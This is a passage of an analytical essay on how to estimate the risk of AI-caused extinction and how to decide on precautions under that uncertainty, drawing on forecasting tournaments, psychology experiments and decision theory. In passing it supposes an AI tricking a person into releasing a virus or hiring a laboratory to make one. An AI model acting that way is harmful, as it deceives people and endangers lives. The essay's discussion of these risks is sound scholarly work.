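By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, checked the forecasts against them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. Its first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

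| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were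 about equally accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The 2025 results do not support that preference. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, in forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years.

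The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about existential risk, and found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. A participant's record therefore gives no reason to favor either 3% or 0.38%. With only 38 questions and small differences in skill, the check could have missed a modest connection.

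Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because we learn little about whether an AI system would seek power from its winning a mathematics medal. Faster progress does make it more probable that people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed systems by 2070, which is one part of Carlsmith's argument. If we raise his credence in that part from 65% to 100% and change nothing else, his total goes from 5.1% to 7.9%. Faster progress might also leave less time to make the systems safe, which would raise the total further.

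*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) uses a simulation to show that even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low if someone checks them before all the deadlines have passed. This is because events that happen early are counted right away, while those that never happen are counted only at the deadline. The olympiad question was about which year AI would win gold, so it had an answer by 2025 only because AI had succeeded. But the three language tests also point to an underestimate, so it is probably real.

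A simple rule of always predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule would keep scoring well until a catastrophe happened.

### Better questions and smaller numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check more of the forecasts in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The institute has also looked for short-term questions whose answers would help people judge the long-term danger. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped to produce 75 questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. In a separate project, the institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk to find similar questions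 that would have answers by 2030. The typical estimate was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The answers can show whose expectations about AI are holding up, but not whether 20% or 0.12% was the right number.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes similar limits in estimating AI risk. Few experts know both how AI is developing and the field it might endanger, and collecting their judgements properly is slow and expensive. Language models might stand in for some of these experts. In cybersecurity, the models' estimates have been consistent with one another and roughly plausible, but comparisons of human and AI forecasters haven't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The paper also says that what makes a good probability distribution is "ultimately subjective".

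People may not have a settled number in mind when they estimate very small probabilities. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same group some examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered these answers, and the percentage scale may have raised the earlier ones. Nobody tried both formats on the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities and might have been more consistent. In 2025 the institute said it was working on better methods for forecasting low probabilities.

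## Does imagining a catastrophe make it seem likelier?

If people have no settled estimate of the risk of extinction, whatever they happen to be picturing could influence the number they give. The psychological reading of the inflation charge is that vividly picturing AI killing everyone raises people's estimates without giving them new evidence. Psychologists have studied effects like this since the 1970s, mostly with elections, illnesses and electric shocks.

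### Imagining an election and an illness

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

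Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Students who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes an experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had more evidence of assertiveness. Most people struggle to think of more than about eight occasions, and those who recalled twelve seem to have taken the struggle as a sign that they weren't assertive.

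If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, trying to imagine something hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in 1985 with an invented disease. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms such as muscle aches and headaches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the disease, imagining having it made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar and less likely when they were hard to picture.

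The effect could therefore raise or lower estimates of AI risk. Thomas Larsen found it very easy to imagine an AI tricking someone into releasing a virus, which may have made that scenario seem more probable to him. But a superintelligence might also use a technology nobody has invented, and someone who tries and fails to picture it may dismiss the possibility too quickly.

Imagining a danger can also correct people's misjudgments of its risk. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* covers two studies from 2021 by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues. In one, people judged the pandemic's risks more accurately after combining the facts with imagined consequences. Those people had real infection data, but nobody has comparable data for extinction by AI.

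### Why a detailed story can seem more probable

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.)

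The longer story can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended whenever the longer story comes true. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging it more probable the conjunction fallacy. The longer story is easier to believe because an invasion gives the two governments a reason to break off relations.

Each analyst in Istanbul estimated only one of the two probabilities, so none of them contradicted himself. Some of those who considered only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion. If so, reading the longer story would have given them good reason to raise their estimate for the suspension, and their mistake was setting it too low.

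The same is true of stories about AI. A person who reads that an AI could hire a laboratory to make a virus may learn of a danger they had overlooked, and can reasonably raise their estimate of extinction by any route. But their estimate of extinction by that one route can't be higher than their estimate of extinction by any route. A reader who thinks extinction by such a virus is 5% likely and extinction by AI is 2% likely has made the analysts' mistake, and needs to change one of the numbers.

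### Probability neglect

The experiments on imagination concern how likely an event seems. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad the outcome would be and not on how likely it is, even if they know the probability.

His main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people to imagine an experiment that might end in a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine that they might lose $20. Both groups said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median prices.

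| Outcome to avoid | Price when the chance is 1% | Price when the chance is 99% | Ratio of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Someone who went by expected value would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a harm as to avoid a 1% chance of it. The amounts people would pay differed by far less than that even when the harm was losing money, and when it was the shock, they barely distinguished the two chances.

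Sunstein tried to show the same thing by asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. When he described the resulting cancer plainly, raising the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 increased the average amount from about $71 to $194. When he added that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs", the same change in risk increased it from about $133 to $241. The second increase was smaller in percentage terms, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 and $108.

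Later experiments gave mixed results. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that people would pay no more to avoid a vividly described cancer when the risk rose tenfold. The payment people wanted for accepting a painful shock also didn't depend on whether the chance was 1% or 100%. Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, had 23 people choose between imaginary drugs with side effects such as insomnia and depression, and then between lotteries in which they could lose the amounts they had said they would pay to avoid those side effects. Participants took less account of probability when choosing drugs than when choosing lotteries.

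Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people real shocks to the foot. The participants repeatedly chose between a stronger shock and a weaker but more probable one. Berns and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave to a probability p, using a standard formula:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values mean people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The median γ for real shocks was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier researchers found for imaginary losses of money.

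With a γ of 0.69, a 1% chance counts as about 4% and a 99% chance as about 95%. Someone who paid in proportion to these weights would pay 24 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. That ratio is much closer to the one for losing $20 than to the one for the shock. Fear of real pain therefore doesn't always make people ignore probability. But the smallest chance in this experiment was one in six, so we can't tell how the participants would have treated 1%. They also saw the two options side by side, which makes probabilities easier to compare.

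Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants knew the probability they faced, so the prices they gave are not evidence that fear makes an outcome seem likelier. The prices better fit the charge that people accept a low probability but act as if it were high. But people who ignore probability may also underreact to large risks, because they would do no more about a 50% risk than a 1% risk.

Sunstein also writes that public discussion of an unlikely danger can make people more concerned about it, even if most of what they hear is reassurance from sources they trust. In a study by the economist Kip Viscusi, people who heard conflicting accounts of a danger from government and industry gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever side it came from. A news report that superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3% could therefore leave readers with an estimate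 closer to 3%, whatever the merits of the two figures.

### Percentages or "1 in X"?

The closest evidence on AI comes from the survey of college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the answer format changed to "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The "1 in X" group saw ten examples before answering, ranging from a coin toss to the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. These examples may have lowered the group's answers by acting as anchors, which are numbers that pull people's later answers towards them. People who answer in percentages also tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times 1 in 30 million. Someone who only meant "possible, but extremely unlikely" could have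 written 1% on one form and 1 in 30 million on the other.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about which change had mattered more, the switch from percentages to odds or the list of very rare events. One thought the list would lower answers more. Another expected the switch to have a large effect even with few examples, because people usually see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. A reader proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning, and others common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples are the main cause, the people shown percentages would give lower answers.

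We can't assume that 1 in 30 million is the more honest answer. Anyone who believed it would have to think a random newborn is three times as likely to become president as AI is to wipe out humanity this century, and few people have evidence that would justify such confidence. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. If these risks all feel alike, the exact figure someone writes down is weak evidence of what they believe.

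AI's share of the total risk varied less with the answer format than the estimates themselves did. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This is only a rough check, because medians don't add up as individual answers do. People apparently had some idea of AI's share of the risk, but not of how large the total risk is.

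An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, partly because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a 600,000-fold difference could still be large. If using odds made the superforecasters' median a thousand times lower and the experts' ten thousand times lower, both would be close to 1 in 300,000, about the chance of dying from lightning, and few governments would treat that as an emergency.

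### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Nancy Jecker and others fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then measured their concern about different dangers.

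Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. The rise in concern is not in itself a sign of bias, because people can learn from a headline as well as be frightened by it.

The result counts against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry about AI. But Nordmann's complaint that concern is scarce was mainly about how ethicists use their time, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. Grant money spent on one topic can't be spent on another, and a parliament that holds a hearing on superintelligence has less time that week for one on biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines in a survey may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

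### Biases that make catastrophe seem smaller

People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who reacts to human extinction in this way will feel little more about eight billion deaths than about eight million. That lowers the priority they give to preventing extinction, but not their estimate of its probability.

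Experience can limit what people prepare for. Kitzmann and Mistele cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that the people responsible for flood defences worried only about losses no greater than those from floods they had recently experienced. According to Sunstein, people who live on flood plains are also much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Nobody can remember human extinction, so a person who relies on memory in this way would never prepare for it.

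Many people treat a small enough probability as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when they learned that the chance of dying in an accident was 1 in 4 million per trip, although the risk adds up over a lifetime of driving.

Whether people give rare events too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learn about them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who instead drew outcomes from each option as often as they liked before choosing. Those who drew outcomes typically did so about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. The chance of never seeing the large loss in seven draws is about 48% (0.9⁷), so many of them would have chosen without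 knowing that it could happen.

People might underestimate the chance of a rare catastrophe if they learn about AI from using it every day without a disaster, and overestimate it if they learn from descriptions of superintelligence. Many AI researchers do both, so it is hard to say whether they would overestimate or underestimate the risk on balance.

### Does the bias affect experts?

These experiments show how experts could come to exaggerate the risk from AI, but none shows that they have. Carroll and Sherman studied students, and the "1 in X" survey covered members of the public. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts were professionals, and their error is a reason to doubt that expertise gives full protection. The longer story raised their answers by a factor of 3.4. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to AI, but if vivid stories had raised the tournament experts' estimates by the same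 factor, the unbiased figure would be about 0.9% instead of 3%, which is still more than twice the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The best evidence about an individual expert comes from Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of existential risk from AI varied with his mood, though his mood is not evidence about AI. But the estimate went down as well as up, and other experts may hold steadier views.

The tournament offers some evidence against a large effect. Participants spent months reading and discussing how humanity might die out, yet few of them changed their minds. If thinking about catastrophes steadily raised people's estimates, the superforecasters' estimates should have risen. But the experts might already have felt the full effect before the tournament, since many had thought about these dangers for years. Their estimates could also be high because, as Nuño suggests, people who find the arguments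 weak tend to leave the subject.

Researchers could test for the bias directly by adapting Carroll's method. They would randomly assign AI experts to describe in detail either how AI might kill everyone or how humanity might come through safely. Each expert would then estimate the probability of extinction, as a percentage or as "1 in X". Because these experts already know the main arguments on both sides, it would be hard to attribute a large gap between the groups to something they learned from the exercise.

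## What is it reasonable to do when the probability is unclear?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, but governments still have to decide whether to restrict the technology, and leaving it alone is a decision too. In spring 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who both write popular blogs, disagreed about what to conclude from this ignorance.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

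In a blog post of 27 March, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) argued roughly as follows.

1. Nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and nobody can predict the long-term effects of AI.
2. The right attitude is therefore "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.
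3. People who argue about AI at length talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". A story of destruction is easy to tell, while it is hard to explain how a whole society will hold together, so they grow more pessimistic the longer they argue.
4. Extinction is a "distant possibility", but so is every other future, so it deserves no special attention.
5. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change. That period is ending anyway, so staying put is not an option. The question is what people get in return for the upheaval, and AI offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks.

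Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge", but he supports research on aligning AI with human aims and has funded some of it. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he believes that worried people are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is "far from certain".

The third step fits the experiments in which people judged an event more likely after imagining it. But a story that is easy to tell can still be true. Describing how a house burns down takes far fewer words than explaining how to build one, but an insurer can't use that difference to estimate how often houses burn.

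The fourth step has a gap, because an outcome can be likely even when each story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose there are 1,000 possible stories about AI, each with a probability of 0.1%. Every one of them is unlikely, as Cowen says. If 3 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 0.3%, and if 300 do, it is 30%. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a similar objection in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argues that most futures are bad once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, and that readers can see this even if they reject most of the details of any one scenario. His claim needs its own support, but Cowen can't answer it by pointing out that each scenario is unlikely.

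### Alexander's reply

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander also thinks humanity will probably survive, as he puts the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, but he objects to inferring safety from uncertainty. He considers three ways to repair the argument, and tests them by imagining that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

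Cowen might mean that events that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so the estimated probability should stay very low until someone has strong evidence for raising it. But nobody has any record of how alien starships or machines smarter than people behave, and people who disagree about the danger will compare it to different past cases.

Cowen might instead be counting possibilities. The aliens could want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. By this reasoning, if killing everyone is one possibility out of a hundred, its probability is 1%. Alexander answers that the possibilities need not be equally likely, and that anyone could push the figure below 0.5% by inventing additional harmless ones.

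Or Cowen might be giving zero probability to anything nobody has proved. Alexander recalls doctors who said, before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people.

These are good objections, but Alexander leaves out the part of the essay about the end of stasis, where Cowen doesn't infer safety from ignorance. Passengers on a plane that is running out of fuel need to know only that landing is better than staying in the air, not that the landing strip is safe. But this part of Cowen's case depends on forecasts. He expects the calm to end soon, the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and attempts at international cooperation to fail. He can't be confident in these forecasts and also hold that nobody can foresee the effects of radical new technologies.

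### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander ends by proposing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50% unless they have a specific reason to choose another number. This is a case of the principle of indifference, under which alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and warned that it could lead to contradictions.

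The philosopher of science John Norton retells Keynes's simplest example in *Problems for Probability*. You know nothing about the colour of a book's cover. If you give red a probability of 1/2 because the cover is either red or not red, the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but they can't add up to more than 1 because the cover can be only one of these colours.

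The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on how the outcomes are divided, if each is treated as equally likely. Someone who asks whether AI will wipe out humanity or not gets 50% for extinction. Someone who asks whether it will wipe out humanity, permanently enslave it or do neither gets one in three. A list of a hundred outcomes gives 1%. Alexander had just rejected that reasoning about the starship, but he gets 50% by applying the same method to a list of two outcomes.

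One suggested fix is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible before treating them as equally likely. With two tossed coins, "one head" is really two outcomes, because either coin could be the head. Norton replies that there is often no finest division, and that equally natural descriptions can give different answers. Suppose all we know about a research project is that it will take between 10 and 100 years at a steady pace. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the chance of finishing within 20 years is 10/90, or 11%. But we could also describe the same range as a pace of between 1% and 10% of the work per year. Finishing within 20 years requires a pace of at least 5%, which has a 5/9, or 56%, chance if every pace is equally likely.

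Under Alexander's rule, a danger that nobody knows anything about starts at 50%, and doubters have to argue it down. The inflation charge applies fully to this rule, which openly turns "nobody knows" into "as likely as not". Nordmann accused Bostrom of doing the same, though Bostrom hadn't quite done it. Alexander's own estimate for AI doesn't come from the rule, since he says he has thought about the question a lot, and nobody is as ignorant about AI as about bloxors. He can also drop the rule and still hold, as he argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that people can give probabilities to events that happen only once.

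Norton accepts the principle's claim that people with no reason to prefer one possibility to another shouldn't prefer it, but he denies that they must express this in probabilities. To someone in complete ignorance, "the cover is red" and "the cover is red or black" have the same support, whereas the second would normally have a higher probability. If Norton is right, ignorance alone can't justify either Alexander's 50% or calling every scenario "pretty unlikely".

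### When is a precaution worth its cost?

People often don't need an exact probability to make a decision, as long as they know which side of a threshold it falls on. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost. The precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × r, so its expected benefit is p × r × L. It is worth taking if this is greater than C, which means

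p > C / (r × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss (L) is valued at $10¹⁶, or about $1.2 million for each person alive, and that a precaution removes a tenth of the risk (r), so r × L is $10¹⁵. The table compares two imaginary precautions, using the median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
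|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programme of research and monitoring | $50 billion | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A long halt to AI development | $20 trillion | 2% | No | Yes |

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth $3.8 trillion to someone who accepts 0.38% and $30 trillion to someone who accepts 3%, so their disagreement matters only for precautions that cost between those two amounts. Both can support the research programme without thinking extinction is likely. Calling the risk "far from certain" is also no objection to the halt, because in this example any probability above 2% is enough to justify it.

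The college graduates who answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 30 million. At that probability, removing a tenth of the risk is worth only about $33 million, and even the research programme would be a waste.

The other figures are as uncertain as the probability. If each precaution removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the thresholds would rise to 1 in 2,000 and 20%. The research programme would still be worth its cost at a probability of 0.38%, but the halt would no longer be worth its cost at 3%. Counting every future generation can make L so large that the thresholds fall almost to zero, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

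Precautions can also add dangers. A halt might hand control of AI to whoever ignores it, or delay inventions that would have prevented another disaster. If a precaution adds q to the probability of an equally bad catastrophe, it is worth taking only if

p > C / (r × L) + q / r.

Suppose q is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Since r is a tenth, each threshold rises by one percentage point. The research programme now needs a probability above 1.005%, so someone who accepts 0.38% should reject it. The added risk raises this threshold 200 times as much as the $50 billion does. The threshold for the halt becomes 3%, so someone who accepts the experts' figure would break even.

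Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations about AI catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Besides doubting the probabilities, they argue that nobody knows how large a policy's effects would be or even whether it would do good or harm. The threshold rule partly answers them because it requires only a rough probability, but it doesn't help if nobody can say whether a policy would reduce the risk or increase it.

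### Choosing without a probability

Philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions when people can't name a probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. It also describes ignorance, where people don't even know all the possible outcomes. Cowen's example of printing is a case of ignorance, since nobody in Gutenberg's time could have listed what printing would lead to. Most of the rules are meant for uncertainty.

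One approach is to use a range of credences instead of a single number. Someone might believe that the probability of extinction by AI lies between 0.38% and 3%, and decline to narrow it further. Leaving aside any added risk, the $50 billion programme is worth its cost throughout this range, so they can support it without settling on a single probability. A $40 trillion halt would have a threshold of 4%, so it would not be worth its cost anywhere in the range. The $20 trillion halt is worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so they need another rule to decide.

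They could choose to be pessimistic and use 3%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for doing so. When people who are averse to ambiguity can't say exactly what the probabilities are, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. People who avoid risk give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. Better forecasts would remove the first reason but not the second.

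A consistent pessimist must also assume the worst about the precaution. If the halt might add anything from 0 to 0.1 percentage points of risk, the pessimist must assume 0.1, and then the halt no longer has a net benefit at 3%. A range is also useless to someone who knows nothing about the probability, because their range runs from 0 to 100%, and almost any precaution would be worthwhile at one end and worthless at the other.

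### Avoiding the worst case

The maximin rule uses no probabilities. People who follow it choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. People following maximin would choose the first option because 6 is better than 5. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, they would be giving up an expected value of 14.9 for one of 6.99.

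Another rule, minimax regret, accounts for missed benefits. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best outcome any available choice would have produced in the same circumstances. People who follow the rule choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed in 1997 how the two rules can conflict. In his example, a lake seems to be dying, and people could add iron acetate to it, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the harm to the animals has a value of −5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work.

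| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers either way | The lake dies either way | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, people would do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of treating the lake (−17). Under minimax regret, they would treat the lake. Hansson considers doing nothing the cautious choice, while other writers think minimax regret captures precaution better.

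A halt to AI development resembles the iron acetate. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the catastrophe could still happen, and people would also have spent $20 trillion. The worst case is then slightly worse with the halt than without it, so someone who applied maximin strictly would oppose the halt, and would oppose the $50 billion programme for the same reason. Maximin supports a precaution only if the precaution rules out the worst case.

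### Gardiner's conditions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a danger. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration is fairly weak. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

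In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stronger version, based on maximin, for a limited set of cases. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls, and would apply maximin only if all four of them hold:

- People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
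- The outcomes are in some adequate sense "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses home insurance as an everyday example. A family that insures its house doesn't much mind losing the premium but couldn't bear to lose the house. He thinks people who disagree about climate change mostly disagree about whether the principle's conditions hold, not about the principle itself.

With AI, anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the probabilities can easily accept the first condition, and extinction is certainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because a patient with a disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. The minimum also has to be guaranteed, and a halt doesn't guarantee one if Cowen is right that the old stability is ending anyway, or if some countries would secretly carry on.

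Requiring outcomes to be realistic keeps the principle from treating every mere possibility as an emergency, and is Gardiner's best defense against the objection that precaution forbids everything. A threat must be plausible, but it need not be probable. David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, suggests judging plausibility by whether a hypothesis is coherent, simple and precise, how much it explains, and whether it resembles anything known. He accepts that people could find a threat plausible on these grounds and still think it almost impossible.

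Carlsmith uses six premises to argue that an AI catastrophe is realistic. Richards and colleagues dispute this by arguing that AI depends on people. But even if Carlsmith is right, his readers know only that the threat deserves some response. Resnik asks for responses that are proportionate and cost-effective, and people can't judge either without some idea of how large the risk is. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule captures what precaution is. Its example is navigation, where people take several kinds of precaution that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

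### Measures that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid the question of probability as far as possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

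The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Actual forecasters disagree widely. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree. Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, a speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did.

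Their advice to governments doesn't depend on the distinction. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Most of these would increase resilience, a society's ability to cope with shocks. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of accidents and more technical expertise in government. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would make an attack with a virus harder whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

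The threshold rule can include such policies. If a measure also brings ordinary benefits worth B, it is worth taking when

p > (C − B) / (r × L).

If the $50 billion programme prevented $60 billion of damage from ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics, it would be worth its cost even if the probability of an AI catastrophe were zero. Superforecasters, experts and people with no estimate could then all support it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust long-range forecasts as much as Cowen does, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction". They still conclude that institutions must prepare for surprises.

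Many of their opponents agree with this part. The AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies" and also favours transparency rules, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Fist and Khan also think some preparation is justified despite substantial uncertainty. They wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to employees of AI companies who had asked governments to slow AI development.

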